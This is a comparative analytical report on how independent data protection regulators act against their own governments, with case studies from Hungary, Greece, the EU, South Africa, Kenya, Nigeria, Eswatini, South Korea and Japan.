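Viktor Orbán's government lost power in Hungary in 2026. On 4 December his successor as prime minister, Péter Magyar, said an internal review had found that the country's main intelligence agency had monitored critics and the opposition without justification, according to Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice*. ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026) reported that the review identified 40 cases that may have legal consequences and that the targets may include journalists.

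Magyar led the main opposition party under Orbán, so he has a political interest in these findings. One of his main examples, an attempt to break into his party's computer system, came to light only in March 2026, four years after the NAIH's inquiry. The review therefore does not prove that the permits Péterfalvi approved were unlawful, but it makes his conclusion harder to accept while the evidence is secret. The permits were also a small part of the total. Hungarian services requested authorisation for such surveillance 18,906 times in 16 years, according to *Törvényesen füleltek-e az Orbán-rendszer titkosszolgálatai?* (Telkes, 2026).

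### Pressure on the Greek investigators

Greece had its own spyware scandal in 2022. Researchers found that someone had infected the phone of the journalist Thanasis Koukakis with Predator, a program similar to Pegasus. Technicians at the European Parliament found an attempt to infect the phone of Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK. The National Intelligence Service (EYP), which answers to the prime minister, had also placed conventional wiretaps on both men. The government called the tapping of Androulakis lawful but wrong, and denied using Predator. The head of the EYP and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned that August.

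Two independent bodies provided for in the constitution dealt with the affair. One, the communications privacy authority (ADAE), checks whether phone tapping is lawful. In 2020 Koukakis asked it whether the state was listening to his calls. In March 2021 parliament barred ADAE from telling people they had been under surveillance for national security reasons, and applied the ban retroactively. ADAE's president, the former judge Christos Rammos, publicly objected. Greece's highest administrative court found the ban unconstitutional in 2024.

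ADAE nevertheless continued to check telephone companies' records. In January 2023 the Supreme Court's chief prosecutor issued an opinion that ADAE had no right to check them on behalf of people who suspected they were under surveillance, and warned of criminal penalties. Later that month Rammos told the opposition leader, Alexis Tsipras, that the EYP had monitored a serving minister and the head of the armed forces.

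In September 2023 a committee of parliament's leaders replaced several of ADAE's members while the authority was preparing to decide whether to fine the EYP. Supporters of the change pointed out that the members' terms had expired, while opposition parties said the vote had fallen short of the required three-fifths majority. Officials who stay on after their terms end have almost no protection, because parliament can replace them whenever it suits the majority.

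The other body, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, found that about 90 people had received text messages designed to install Predator. It fined Intellexa, a company linked to the spyware, €50,000 in January 2023 for failing to cooperate with its inquiry. It did not sanction any state body over Predator, and in July 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor concluded that no state agency had been involved.

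The same data protection authority fined ministries over other matters while the government from the Predator affair was still in power. In 2024 it fined the migration ministry €175,000 over surveillance systems in asylum camps. It also fined the interior ministry €400,000 after the email addresses of Greek voters abroad reached a politician from the governing party. The authority's limited action on Predator is therefore more likely due to the secrecy of intelligence work than to a general fear of ministers.

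### Europol keeps the data

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises Europol, the EU's police agency. National police forces send Europol large datasets, which can include data on people with no connection to a crime. Europol was allowed to process data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, witnesses and victims, but it stored these datasets without identifying who belonged to which category. The EDPS opened an inquiry in 2019 and formally admonished Europol in 2020.

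On 3 January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor ordered Europol to sort new datasets within six months of receiving them and to delete data on people it could not place in a permitted category. Europol had one year to do the same for the datasets it already held.

A new Europol regulation took effect on 28 June 2022. It gave Europol up to three years to sort data in some cases. Two transitional articles allowed it to keep using older datasets under certain conditions, although the EDPS had found that Europol had no right to keep them. The legislation undid much of the EDPS's order, though no court had found the order wrong.

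The EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the two articles. In September 2023 the court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the articles did not directly affect the EDPS's own legal position, so it did not consider whether they were lawful.

The European Commission had proposed the reform in December 2020, so it did not begin as a response to the order. It is also normal for legislators to change rules they think hamper the police, and they did so in public, unlike a minister who quietly pressures a commissioner. But national ministers sit in the Council, which adopted the regulation with the European Parliament, and police forces under those ministers had supplied the data. The CJEU had used the EDPS as a model of independence in its German and Hungarian judgments. That independence protected the EDPS's right to make the order, but legislators could still change the law behind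 it.

### Incumbents, leaders and prior exposure

| Case | Government responsible | Who brought the facts to light | What the authority did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch tax administration | Had resigned, but its parties returned to power | Journalists and parliament | Imposed fines of €6.45 million |
| Portuguese census | In office | Citizens who complained and the authority | Stopped data transfers and fined INE €4.3 million |
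| Polish voter data, under Nowak | In office | Citizens, the ombudsman and the courts | Rejected complaints |
| Polish voter data, under Wróblewski | Out of office | The same, with final judgments | Imposed two fines, one of which a court annulled |
| Hungarian Pegasus | In office | Journalists | Found no abuse |
| Greek Predator and phone tapping | In office | Journalists, researchers and ADAE | Exposed phone tapping; fined a company |
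| Europol | Not applicable | The EDPS | Ordered deletion, which legislation partly undid |

Both times an authority in the table fined a minister, the government responsible had already resigned or lost power. The Greek fines on ministries show that an authority can also act against an incumbent government, but neither of those affairs threatened the prime minister as much as Predator did.

Journalists exposed both the Hungarian and Dutch affairs, but only the Dutch authority imposed fines, so press coverage alone does not explain why some authorities acted. The Dutch minister had admitted the violations, and Wróblewski could rely on final court judgments, so neither authority had to be the first to declare officially that the government had broken the law. In Hungary, officials insisted that the surveillance was lawful and kept the evidence secret.

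Leadership mattered most where such support was missing. Rammos continued to investigate despite a prosecutor's warning, and the EDPS uncovered Europol's violation through its own inquiry. Nowak did not change course even after the Warsaw court's rulings. These well-known cases may not be typical, because a regulator attracts little attention when it quietly persuades a ministry to delete a database or never asks about it.

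Hungary may soon allow a comparison of the same regulator's decisions under two governments. Poland cannot, because it changed its government and its regulator within weeks of each other. Grica (2026), in *Vizsgálatot indít az adatvédelmi hatóság a tévesen ügynöknek bélyegzett megfigyeltek ügyében*, reports that Péterfalvi still led the NAIH in November 2026, when he announced an inquiry into the cases of surveillance targets wrongly described as agents in old state security files. If he also reopened the Pegasus files and reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, the change of government would be the most likely reason.

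## African regulators under presidents and ministries

The legal protection of data protection authorities varies far more in Africa than in the EU. South Africa's parliament nominates the members of the country's authority, and they cannot be removed without its support. Uganda's authority is an office inside the government's information technology agency. If legal protection makes a regulator tougher on the state, the effect should be easier to find in Africa than in Europe.

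### Protection on paper

In 2014 the African Union adopted the Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. According to Abdulrauf, each state that joins must set up "an independent administrative authority" for data protection. Its members may not belong to the government or be business executives who own shares in technology companies. Abdulrauf criticises the treaty and similar regional rules in West and Southern Africa for not regulating how governments appoint the members.

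Most African states have not accepted even this much. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma and Faturoti, 2025) counted 15 ratifications among the African Union's 55 members by 2024. According to Abdulrauf, the regional rules have also had little influence on national laws, partly because the African Union has much less authority over its members than the EU, whose Commission could sue Germany, Austria and Hungary. Africa's network of data protection authorities could refuse to admit authorities that lack independence, but it seems to require only that the country has a privacy law.

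By June 2023, 36 African countries had data protection laws, all of which provided for an authority. Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* found that 16 of the 36 authorities were structurally independent, meaning they were not part of another public body and did not take instructions from one. The other 20 either lacked this independence or had an unclear status. Eleven countries protected the head of the authority against undue removal, 11 did not, and the law was ambiguous in the other 14. An ambiguous law may give a commissioner little protection, because the commissioner would have to be removed and then sue to find out whether the law applied.

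The state budget or the legislature funded the authority in 24 countries. In 22, the authority could also earn its own income or accept outside funding. This makes it less dependent on the finance ministry but may make it more dependent on whoever pays.

A later survey, *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025), counted 38 countries with such laws by March 2024. It examined 20 laws available in English, focusing on penalties and procedures, and did not repeat the count of independent authorities. All 20 laws apply to public bodies as well as companies, and 13 allow people to sue over a violation themselves. In those 13 countries, a citizen may be able to take a ministry to court even if the authority is unwilling to act.

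### Abdulrauf's grades

Abdulrauf graded the laws of several mainly English-speaking countries by how much of the GDPR's standard of independence they contain. A "robust" law contains most of it. A "minimalist" law requires independence but leaves out the details, and a "moderate" law falls in between. At the "extreme" end, the law either does not require independence or does not create a separate authority.

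| Grade | Country | Clauses that decide the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | South Africa | The authority is "subject only to the Constitution and to the law". The National Assembly recommends its members, and a committee of the Assembly must find grounds before anyone can remove them. Parliament sets the budget. |
| Moderate | Kenya | The commissioner acts independently, serves six years and can lose office only on defined grounds. The President appoints, with the National Assembly's approval. The Public Service Commission has a large role in choosing the commissioner and staff. |
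| Minimalist | Ghana | The President alone appoints the board and the director. The board includes ministry representatives, and a minister may give it directives on policy. |
| Minimalist | Mauritius | The authority has "complete independence" and nobody may direct it, but the law does not secure its budget or the commissioner's tenure. |
| Extreme | Uganda | The law does not mention independence and places the authority under the National Information Technology Authority. |
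| Extreme | Zimbabwe | The law does not require independence, and the telecommunications regulator exercises the authority's powers. |

The grades are a useful summary, but some are debatable. Ghana's law never mentions independence, so by Abdulrauf's definition it belongs with the extreme cases. Mauritius has the same grade as Ghana, although its law forbids the kind of ministerial direction that Ghana's expressly allows. Zimbabwe's law requires companies' data protection officers to work independently but has no such requirement for the state body that supervises them.

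Kenya's grade may be too generous. Juma and Faturoti object that the Kenyan and Nigerian laws both give a minister broad powers to issue directives to the authority. In Europe, the CJEU treated freedom from instructions as essential, so such a power would outweigh several smaller safeguards. South Africa's law is robust but also has weak points. A full-time member needs the justice minister's written consent for other paid work, and the authority must consult the finance minister when it appoints staff.

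### South Africa fines its justice department

South Africa's authority, the Information Regulator, began work in December 2016 and has been able to enforce the Protection of Personal Information Act, known as POPIA, since 2021. It cannot fine an organisation as soon as it finds a violation. The usual procedure is:

1. The Regulator sends an enforcement notice that orders changes by a deadline.
2. The organisation can appeal to the High Court within 30 days.
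3. If the organisation makes the changes in time, the Regulator cannot fine it, as the law firm Michalsons (2026) points out.
4. If it does not, the Regulator can send an infringement notice with a fine of up to R10 million.
5. The organisation has 30 days to pay, agree on instalments or choose to stand trial.
6. If it does none of these, the Regulator can ask a court to confirm the fine.

Fines punish organisations for ignoring the Regulator, so a public body that broke the law badly but then obeyed the Regulator would not appear in the figures.

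The Department of Justice and Constitutional Development suffered a cyberattack in 2021 and lost about 1,200 files. It had let the licences for its antivirus, intrusion detection and security monitoring software lapse. In May 2023 the Information Regulator gave the department 31 days to prove that it had renewed them, according to the regulator's *Enforcement Notice Issued to the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development*. The department also had to start disciplinary proceedings against the officials responsible.

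The department neither reported back nor appealed, and on 3 July the Regulator fined it R5 million, as SAnews' *Information Regulator fines Justice Department* (2023) reported. That was about $279,000 at the time.

In October the department's director-general told a parliamentary committee that the department had missed the appeal deadline because of a staff member's mistake, according to Mail & Guardian's *Justice department to challenge R5 million fine in court* (2023). The department asked a court to review the fine instead. It argued, according to the technology news site ITWeb, that the notice did not specify the offences or their dates, or explain how the Regulator had arrived at the amount. The fine was still in dispute at the end of August 2026.

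South Africa's justice minister, Ronald Lamola, was in office when the Regulator fined his department. This made the department a harder target than the ministers whom European authorities fined in the Dutch and Polish cases, where the governments responsible had already resigned or lost power. The department also has ties to the Regulator. A report reposted by NGO Pulse describes it as overseeing the Regulator, although POPIA makes the Regulator accountable to the National Assembly. Still, the case involved expired antivirus licences, which were embarrassing for the minister but did not threaten the government.

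### An order to the police

The Regulator's case against the police concerned more serious harm. In July 2022 a mob raped eight women in Krugersdorp, near Johannesburg. Police officers shared the victims' names, addresses and identity numbers on WhatsApp, and the details then spread on social media.

The Information Regulator investigated on its own initiative. It issued a summons when the police gave it too little detail about the leak, according to its announcement, *Regulator Issues a Summons Against South African Police Service*. In May 2023 it ordered the police to inform the victims within 31 days, apologise in major newspapers and on social media, investigate the officers involved and teach data protection in all police training, according to Michalsons.

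The national police commissioner, Fannie Masemola, apologised publicly. The South African Government's *Police apologises for leaking personal information of Krugersdorp rape victims* adds that an internal inquiry found the release inappropriate but without "ill-intent". The police do not appear among the recipients of the Regulator's largest fines, as one would expect if they obeyed in time.

An apology and better training may be worth more to the victims than a transfer between public accounts. The order's value depends mainly on whether officers still share victims' details, which the apology does not show.

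### The court sides with the education department

In the Regulator's longest dispute with a ministry, the courts have so far ruled for the ministry. South African newspapers publish the results of matric, the final school examinations. For several years the Department of Basic Education had supplied them with examination numbers and results but no names, which a 2022 court order authorised.

In November 2024 the Regulator ordered the department to stop publishing pupils' results. It argued that pupils receive consecutive numbers and sit in that order, so they could work out each other's results. It wanted the department to obtain consent before publication and to redesign the numbers. The department did not promise to comply, and the Information Regulator's *Media Statement Infringement Notice DBE* (2025) announced a second fine of R5 million.

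The courts then dealt with the dispute in several stages:

- On 8 January 2025 a judge struck the Regulator's urgent application off the court's list, as the Information Regulator (2025) acknowledged.
- Both sides agreed to suspend the order and the fine until the courts had decided, according to Moonstone's *DBE gets temporary relief from R5m fine*.
- On 12 December 2025 the High Court set aside both, as the Information Regulator's *The Regulator to Study the Court Judgment* (2025) reported with disappointment.
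- On 31 December the Regulator applied for permission to appeal. The Information Regulator's *The Regulator Files an Application to Appeal the Judgment* (2025) argued that this brought the ban back into force.
- The department still planned to publish the next results on 13 January 2026, according to Mawson (2026), in *Education dept to defy InfoReg as court date looms*.
- On 3 June the High Court refused permission to appeal and ordered the Regulator to pay the department's legal costs, ITWeb reported.

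The Regulator has since turned to the Supreme Court of Appeal, as Werksmans' *The regulator is watching* (2026) notes.

In its main judgment, the High Court held that POPIA protects information only if it identifies a person "without more". To identify a classmate, a pupil would have to remember both their own number and the seating arrangement. According to Michalsons, the judges called the Regulator's theory a "poorly constructed thought experiment" that no evidence supported. The department filed its appeal six days late, but the court excused the delay because it was short and did the Regulator no real harm.

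The Regulator showed independence by pursuing a ministry for almost two years over a practice that newspaper editors also defended. But independence protects a regulator equally whether its case is weak or strong. A tally of fines against the state would include this R5 million fine, even though the High Court found no violation. Because it lost, the Regulator has also had to pay the department's legal costs twice.

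### What public bodies have paid

Four of the Regulator's five largest fines went to public bodies. BusinessTech's *Two departments nailed with R5 million fines in South Africa* (2026) lists what had happened to them by 31 August 2026:

| Organisation | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | R5 million | In dispute |
| Department of Basic Education | R5 million | Before the courts |
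| Blouberg municipality | R500,000, later R250,000 | The Regulator is trying to collect it |
| Electoral commission | R100,000 | Paid |
| Lancet Laboratories, a medical testing company | About R100,000 | Paid |

The Regulator had fined public bodies R10.6 million and collected R100,000, less than 1 percent. Only the electoral commission had paid, and no government department had. Like the Regulator, the commission is not under the executive and must be independent. The constitution lists it among the institutions that support democracy.

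The Blouberg case shows how a court can help the Regulator. The municipality had published a staff member's personal information on its website. It removed the information but missed the deadlines in both the enforcement notice and the infringement notice, so the Regulator went to court. According to the Information Regulator (2026), a judge confirmed the fine in April 2026 but halved it because only one person was affected, the municipality had corrected the problem and it had no earlier violations. The Regulator had still not received the money five months later.

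The Regulator wants parliament to let it fine organisations as soon as it finds a violation. This would stop public bodies from avoiding a penalty by complying at the last moment. It would not make a department pay, because a department can dispute an immediate fine in court for just as long as a later one.

The Information Regulator's orders show its priorities better than its fines do. Its *Enforcement Notices* lists seven orders under POPIA. Four went to public bodies (the police, the justice and education departments, and a college) and three to companies, including WhatsApp. The list is incomplete; for example, it omits an order to the South African Bureau of Standards, a public body that the Regulator found had weak security and collected excessive information.

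A judicial inquiry into crime and political interference in the justice system has referred several matters to the Regulator, including the alleged misuse of personal information by a former city manager. The Regulator has finished investigating that case and passed it to its enforcement committee. Acting against people with political protection would be a stronger sign of independence than a fine over software licences.

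### Reappointment after the fines

President Cyril Ramaphosa reappointed Pansy Tlakula, who chaired the Regulator throughout these disputes, to a second five-year term in December 2021 (Engineering News, *Ramaphosa reappoints four members of Information Regulator for five-year term*). The Regulator had not published an enforcement notice by then, so her reappointment does not show how the government treats a regulator that has fined it.

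Alison Tilley was a part-time member of the Regulator when it fined both departments. In June 2026 the parliamentary committee on justice unanimously recommended her for a new term (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). Parliament also announced that the National Assembly had approved the recommendation and sent it on for the final appointment. She kept parliament's support despite the fines, and POPIA puts parliament in charge of choosing members. In Ghana, where the President appoints members without consulting anyone, she would have needed only the executive's support.

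### Kenya acts mostly against companies

Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019. Juma and Faturoti report that the country's data protection authority issued more decisions in 2023 than any other in Africa, but the fines totaled only about $124,700.

Much of this work concerned online lenders. The authority had received over 1,000 complaints and formally admitted 555, more than half of them about digital lending. It audited 40 lenders and issued at least three fines and five enforcement notices. One lender, Mulla Pride, repeatedly called and texted people to demand repayment of loans that strangers had taken out. Six people complained within 40 days, and the authority fined the company 2,975,000 shillings. In 2022 it had fined the Chinese phone maker Oppo 5 million shillings.

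Kenyan law caps fines at 5 million shillings or 1 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A lender with a turnover of 100 million shillings would pay at most 1 million, and a phone company with a thousand times the turnover would pay at most 5 million. Juma and Faturoti worry that large companies may treat such fines as a running cost, and a ministry could easily do the same.

Kenya's law covers public bodies too. Juma and Faturoti cite the authority's data impact assessments of government agencies as evidence that it is willing to confront the state. These assessments check for privacy risks in how an agency uses data. They can prevent harm if the agency acts on the findings, but they burden it far less than an order to shut down a database. Juma and Faturoti report no action against a Kenyan state body as severe as South Africa's fine on its justice department.

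Part of the reason may be that Kenya's law exempts uses of data that are necessary for national security or the public interest. "Public interest" is much broader than national security, and a ministry could invoke it for almost any large database. Juma and Faturoti also think the threat from al-Shabaab, an armed group based in neighbouring Somalia, has led Kenya to put security above privacy, leaving little oversight of how government agencies use personal data.

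The authority may also target companies for financial reasons. Juma and Faturoti describe fines as a significant source of income for both the Kenyan and the Nigerian authority. An authority that depends on fines has a reason to choose targets that pay promptly, and South Africa's experience suggests that ministries do not pay promptly.

Juma and Faturoti conclude that Kenya's authority is relatively free from political interference, citing its legal protection, its direct funding from the National Assembly and its growing number of high-profile cases. But most of the cases they describe are against companies, and a government that wants to stop abusive lending has no reason to interfere with those. Only a case that the government wanted dropped would test the authority's freedom.

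### Nigeria's identity data

Until 2023, Nigeria had no comprehensive data protection statute. An information technology agency under the communications ministry issued a data protection regulation and enforced it, first directly and later through a bureau. Powerful organisations argued that the regulation was not binding, but in 2021 the agency penalised a private lender, Soko Loan, for invading people's privacy. A regulator under a ministry can therefore act against a company that the ministry does not want to protect.

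The Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 created a separate commission. Its commissioner is subordinate to a council, a minister can issue directives, and much of the commission's money comes from other regulators, which may themselves hold personal data or want to protect the industries they supervise. Juma and Faturoti recommend that the commissioner chair the council and be able to decide against its view.

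The new law allows higher fines than Kenya's. An organisation of "major importance" can be fined 10 million naira or 2 percent of its annual gross revenue, whichever is higher. In 2023 Nigerian banks and other institutions received fines of over 350 million naira for privacy violations.

Two events in 2024 suggest how differently Nigeria treats foreign companies and its own databases. In July the country's consumer protection agency fined Meta, the American owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, $220 million for violating consumer and data law. Raji and colleagues call this arguably the largest fine of its kind in Africa, where most penalties are below $1 million. A month earlier, the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative had reported that sensitive government data about Nigerians was for sale online for 100 naira, less than ten US cents. Some of the data was held by the National Identity Management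 Commission, which runs the national identity system. The government denied the report, then began an investigation.

The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. A consumer agency fined Meta, so the fine is not evidence about the data protection commission. Large companies also receive larger fines everywhere, and investigating a leak takes time. It would be fairer to compare how the same regulator handled two leaks of similar size, one from a bank and one from the identity commission.

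### A dependent regulator that fined a public fund

Raji and colleagues name seven prominent sanctions from recent years. Five were against companies: Meta, Soko Loan, Oppo, the telephone operator Africell in Angola and the ride-hailing app Yango in Côte d'Ivoire. The other two were against public bodies: the South African justice department and a public fund in Eswatini that compensates road accident victims.

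Eswatini's communications commission decided the road accident fund case because it also enforces the country's data protection law. Abdulrauf puts Zimbabwe at the extreme end for a similar arrangement. Yet in 2023 the commission fined the fund 150,000 emalangeni (equal to 150,000 South African rand), more than any South African public body had paid by August 2026. A regulator therefore does not need a robust statute to fine a public body. But a road accident fund has far less political weight than a justice ministry, and the executive may not have minded the fine.

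These seven cases fit the expectation that regulators of all kinds find it easier to punish companies, especially foreign ones, than the state. However, the cases all attracted attention, so they are not a representative sample.

### Age, money, publicity and courts

South Africa has the strongest statute in Abdulrauf's comparison and the clearest record of enforcement against its own government. Defenders of independence would predict this, but other differences between the countries could also explain it.

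A new authority needs time to hire investigators and write procedures, so age may account for some of Nigeria's weakness. Age does not explain the difference between Kenya and South Africa, because their regulators were at a similar stage. Kenya's authority fined Oppo in December 2022, and South Africa's Regulator fined the justice department about six months later, two years after it gained the power to enforce POPIA.

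Budgets do not explain the ranking either. The South African Regulator had a budget of R27 million in 2018/19, which two researchers cited by Abdulrauf called "woefully low", and it complained that it had no permanent office. Mauritius reported a severe staff shortage in 2018 and lost two more employees the next year. A lack of money probably affects which cases an authority can finish more than which ones it is willing to start. A ministry can afford years of litigation, and a small regulator that loses a case has fewer resources for the next one.

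If independent regulators publish more about their work than other regulators do, researchers will overestimate the difference in enforcement between them. South Africa's Regulator names the public bodies it investigates, publishes many of its orders and holds briefings on unpaid fines. In Nigeria, Juma and Faturoti found little detailed documentation of individual cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commission corrected ministries in private or left them alone.

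The courts may matter most. South African judges confirmed a fine on a municipality and annulled one on a ministry within five months, which suggests that they decided on the merits rather than favouring the state or the Regulator. A regulator that expects a fair hearing has more reason to challenge a ministry. Abdulrauf observes that even judges struggle to stay independent in countries with weaker democracies. A strong data protection statute would achieve less there, because a ministry could ignore an order and expect the courts to take its side. Juma and Faturoti leave the courts out of their comparison, so we cannot tell from it how much of the difference between Kenya and Nigeria is due to judges.

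South Africa was also used to independent watchdogs before POPIA, because its constitution already protected six of them, including a human rights commission and an auditor-general. This tradition may have produced both a strong statute and a regulator willing to use it. Abdulrauf writes that politicians in many other countries distrust independent bodies because these might one day turn against them.

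Nigeria may offer a better test than a comparison between countries, because it moved data protection from an agency under a ministry to a commission with its own statute in 2023, while keeping the same courts and much the same political system. If the commission published its decisions, researchers could check whether it took action over state databases more often than its predecessor did.

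## Asian regulators under presidents, prime ministers and ministries

EU law keeps data protection authorities outside the ministries. Asian governments have put theirs under a prime minister, a president, a ministry or the police, and Singapore and Malaysia exempt the state from their data protection laws. Comparing these arrangements can test the simplest argument for independence, that a regulator's place in government decides whether it acts against the state.

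| Position of the regulator | Countries | Does the law bind state bodies? |
|---|---|---|
| Under the Prime Minister, with legal protection | South Korea, Japan | Yes |
| Appointed by or answerable to the President | Indonesia, Sri Lanka, the Philippines | Yes, with exceptions |
| Appointed or overseen by a ministry | India, Thailand | Yes, with exceptions, and India's government can add more |
| Under a ministry | Singapore, Malaysia | No |
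| Inside the police ministry or the party apparatus | Vietnam, China | Yes, but the regulator belongs to the same apparatus |

Greenleaf, who drew up the list of twelve attributes, examined the Asia-Pacific authorities in a companion article in 2012. His 2014 book covers all 26 Asian jurisdictions (Greenleaf 2018, in *Asian Data Privacy Laws*). The main data protection laws of Thailand, China, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Vietnam are newer than both the article and the book.

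### South Korea's commission under the Prime Minister

South Korea and Japan each have a Personal Information Protection Commission under the Prime Minister. South Korea's took its present form in 2020. Before that, the President, the National Assembly and the Chief Justice each chose five of its 15 members, and the interior ministry did most of the enforcement.

The commission's legal basis, as of March 2023, is set out in Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023). It is a central administrative agency, and the Prime Minister can normally direct such agencies and cancel their decisions. The act removes this power over three kinds of work:

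- investigating violations and deciding what to do about them
- handling complaints and disputes
- assessing the privacy risks of draft laws, which ministries must submit to the commission

This protects the commission from the power that the CJEU objected to in Germany. Korea's Prime Minister can still direct the commission's general policy, but not its decisions about whether a ministry broke the law.

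The rules on appointments are weaker. The President appoints all nine commissioners. The Prime Minister proposes the chair and vice-chair, the chair proposes two more members, the President's party recommends two and other parties recommend three. The government's side therefore proposes or recommends six of the nine. A majority of the members present decides each case. Members serve three years, one year less than the GDPR's minimum, and can serve a second consecutive term.

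Commissioners do have protection against removal. They can lose office only for long illness, a listed disqualification such as joining a political party, or a violation of duties under "this Act or any other Act". A government looking for a pretext to remove a commissioner would probably use the last ground, because it covers any breach of duty, however small.

### Korean fines on public institutions

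The Korean commission fines public bodies regularly, and the amounts have been rising. These are some of its penalties, leaving out smaller sums that it added in several cases:

| Public body | Fine in won | Date | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Center for the Rights of the Child | 863 million | August 2026 | Lost storage devices holding records of missing children and adoptees |
| National Research Foundation | 703 million | January 2026 | A hacker obtained data on 120,000 people |
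| Government Employees Pension Service | 532 million | March 2026 | Illegal access to personal data |
| Gangbuk District Office, Seoul | 378 million | March 2026 | Illegal access to personal data |
| Ministry of the Interior and Safety | 273 million | May 2026 | Leaks from the government's online service portal |
| Ministry of Justice | 1 million | 2022 | Did not disclose which companies handled travellers' facial data |

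The children's centre received the largest fine the commission has imposed on a public institution, roughly $600,000. Financial News' *NCRC Hit With Heavy Penalty for Leaking 1.17 Million Records* (2026) describes how staff kept hard drives, memory sticks and CDs in office drawers without logging who took them, and did not notice when some went missing. One CD held about 1.14 million items of information, including adoptees' names and addresses. The commission also recommended that the health ministry supervise the centre more closely.

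The interior ministry is a more powerful target, and it used to enforce the same law. Programming errors in its portal exposed the records of 1,233 people in April 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government24 Personal Data Leak Caused by Negligence*. The ministry had skipped a test that might have caught one of the errors, and it reported part of the leak after the 72-hour deadline.

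A commission under the Prime Minister can therefore fine a central ministry. But these leaks happened before President Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025, so the fine did not punish a decision by his government. A leak in June 2026 is a harder test because it happened under the current government. It exposed the data of thousands of applicants, and some of their business ideas, on "Startup for All", a platform of the ministry for small businesses.

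An opposition member of parliament, Lee Yang-soo, used that leak to argue that the state is punished too lightly. Yoo (2026) reports in *Disparity in Data Breach Fines* that the commission had recently fined the online retailer Coupang 624.7 billion won. That is more than 700 times the largest fine on a public body.

Most of this gap comes from the law, which caps fines at 3 percent of revenue for companies and 2 billion won for public bodies without revenue. That 2 billion won cap is only 0.3 percent of Coupang's fine. A fine's share of the maximum is a better measure of how strict the commission is. The children's centre paid 43 percent of the cap and the interior ministry about 14 percent, which seems reasonable given how many more records the centre lost.

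The commission also grades 1,464 public institutions on how well they protect data. A bad grade can hurt public managers more directly than a fine, because they can pass the fine on to taxpayers while the grade stays with the institution they run. The Asia Business Daily's *Public Institutions with Data Breaches to Face Up to 20-Point Deductions* (2026) reports that the commission was doubling the largest deduction for a data breach to 20 points.

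### The faces of 170 million travellers

In all but one of the cases in the table, the public body had failed to secure its data. No government wants such leaks, so a regulator that punishes them does not obstruct a minister's plans. The exception was the justice ministry, which had used the data on purpose.

From 2019, South Korea's justice and science ministries built an artificial intelligence system to identify and track people at the border. Without the travellers' consent, they gave private companies access to facial images and details such as nationality, gender and age, which officials had collected at immigration checks. *Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) puts the number of people affected at more than 170 million, including foreigners.

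Korean media revealed the project in October 2021. The commission investigated from December to the following April and found the system "generally legitimate". It reasoned as follows:

1. Features that software extracts from a face are sensitive data. A ministry needs consent to use them, or another law that requires or permits it.
2. The Immigration Act permits the state to collect biometric data at the border, so consent was unnecessary.
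3. The state had collected the images for border control. Training a border control system served the same purpose.
4. The companies worked for the ministry and had no separate interest in the data, so the ministry had outsourced the work and had not handed the data to outsiders.

The only notable violation remaining was that the ministry had not told the public which companies it had hired. It paid 1 million won, about $700, for this failure.

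Each of the last three steps favoured the ministry. The third is the most doubtful, since a traveller who looks into a camera at passport control would hardly expect to be training a company's software. But a weak law may explain the result just as well as deference to the ministry. Lee and colleagues point out that the data protection act does not specify how clearly another law must permit the use of sensitive data. A fully independent commission applying the same act could have reached the same conclusion.

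Criticism from the press and civil society did more than the commission to end the project. It led the government to stop the project in December 2021, and the facial data were destroyed in March 2022, before the commission had finished its inquiry. The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* reports that the court dismissed a challenge in February 2026 because there was nothing left to stop. The court therefore did not decide whether the project had been constitutional.

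The commission was also restrained in a more recent case. Since December 2025 the science ministry has been testing a system that compares the faces of people activating a mobile phone service with their ID photos, as part of a government campaign against phone fraud. After civic groups complained, the commission investigated and recommended improvements, Digital Today reported. The ministry may well accept them, but the commission has used fines mainly for carelessness and much softer measures for programmes that ministers chose.

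### Japan's commission and the Digital Agency

Japan's Prime Minister appoints the chair and eight members of the Japanese commission, but both houses of parliament must consent. Members serve five years, can be reappointed and can be removed only for good cause in limited circumstances. The European Commission describes these rules in its decision that Japan protects personal data adequately, which Proteus-Cyber reproduces in part. The EU accepted the Japanese arrangement, and later the Korean one, as sufficient for data transfers, although both commissions are under a prime minister.

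The Japanese commission's best-known case against the state concerned My Number, the identity number Japan gives every resident. People could link their number to a bank account to receive public benefits. Some did this on shared terminals at municipal help desks and forgot to log out, so the next person's account was linked to the previous user's number. The mistake put the data of 940 people at risk, and the government later found another 227 possible cases.

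The Digital Agency, which ran the system, had the Prime Minister as its formal head. The affair had also weakened public support for his cabinet. The Japan Times (2023) reported in July that the commission was considering administrative guidance, a formal request to correct a problem, and called this a "rare step" against the agency. The case then developed as follows:

1. In June 2023 the agency submitted a report, which the commission judged insufficient.
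2. In July the commission inspected the agency's premises.
3. On 20 September it issued guidance to the Digital Agency and the National Tax Agency. According to The Japan Times, this was the first guidance the Digital Agency had received since its launch in 2021.
4. The Digital Agency had to report on its improvements by 31 October.

In *Further Strengthening personal data Conservation*, the Digital Agency promised to take the guidance seriously. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *マイナンバーカード等に係る各種事案に対する個人情報保護委員会の対応について* (2023) reviews the agency's progress and lists its changes. The agency had already added a safeguard against forgotten log-outs in June. In October it increased its data protection team from two people to nine. It also clarified who must report a leak and planned its first audits of how it handled personal data.

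The changes seem to have affected how the agency worked in practice. The commission had criticised the agency for reporting the first errors too slowly, and when the agency found the 227 additional cases, it reported them under its new procedure. Few enforcement records contain even this much evidence of what a ministry did afterwards.

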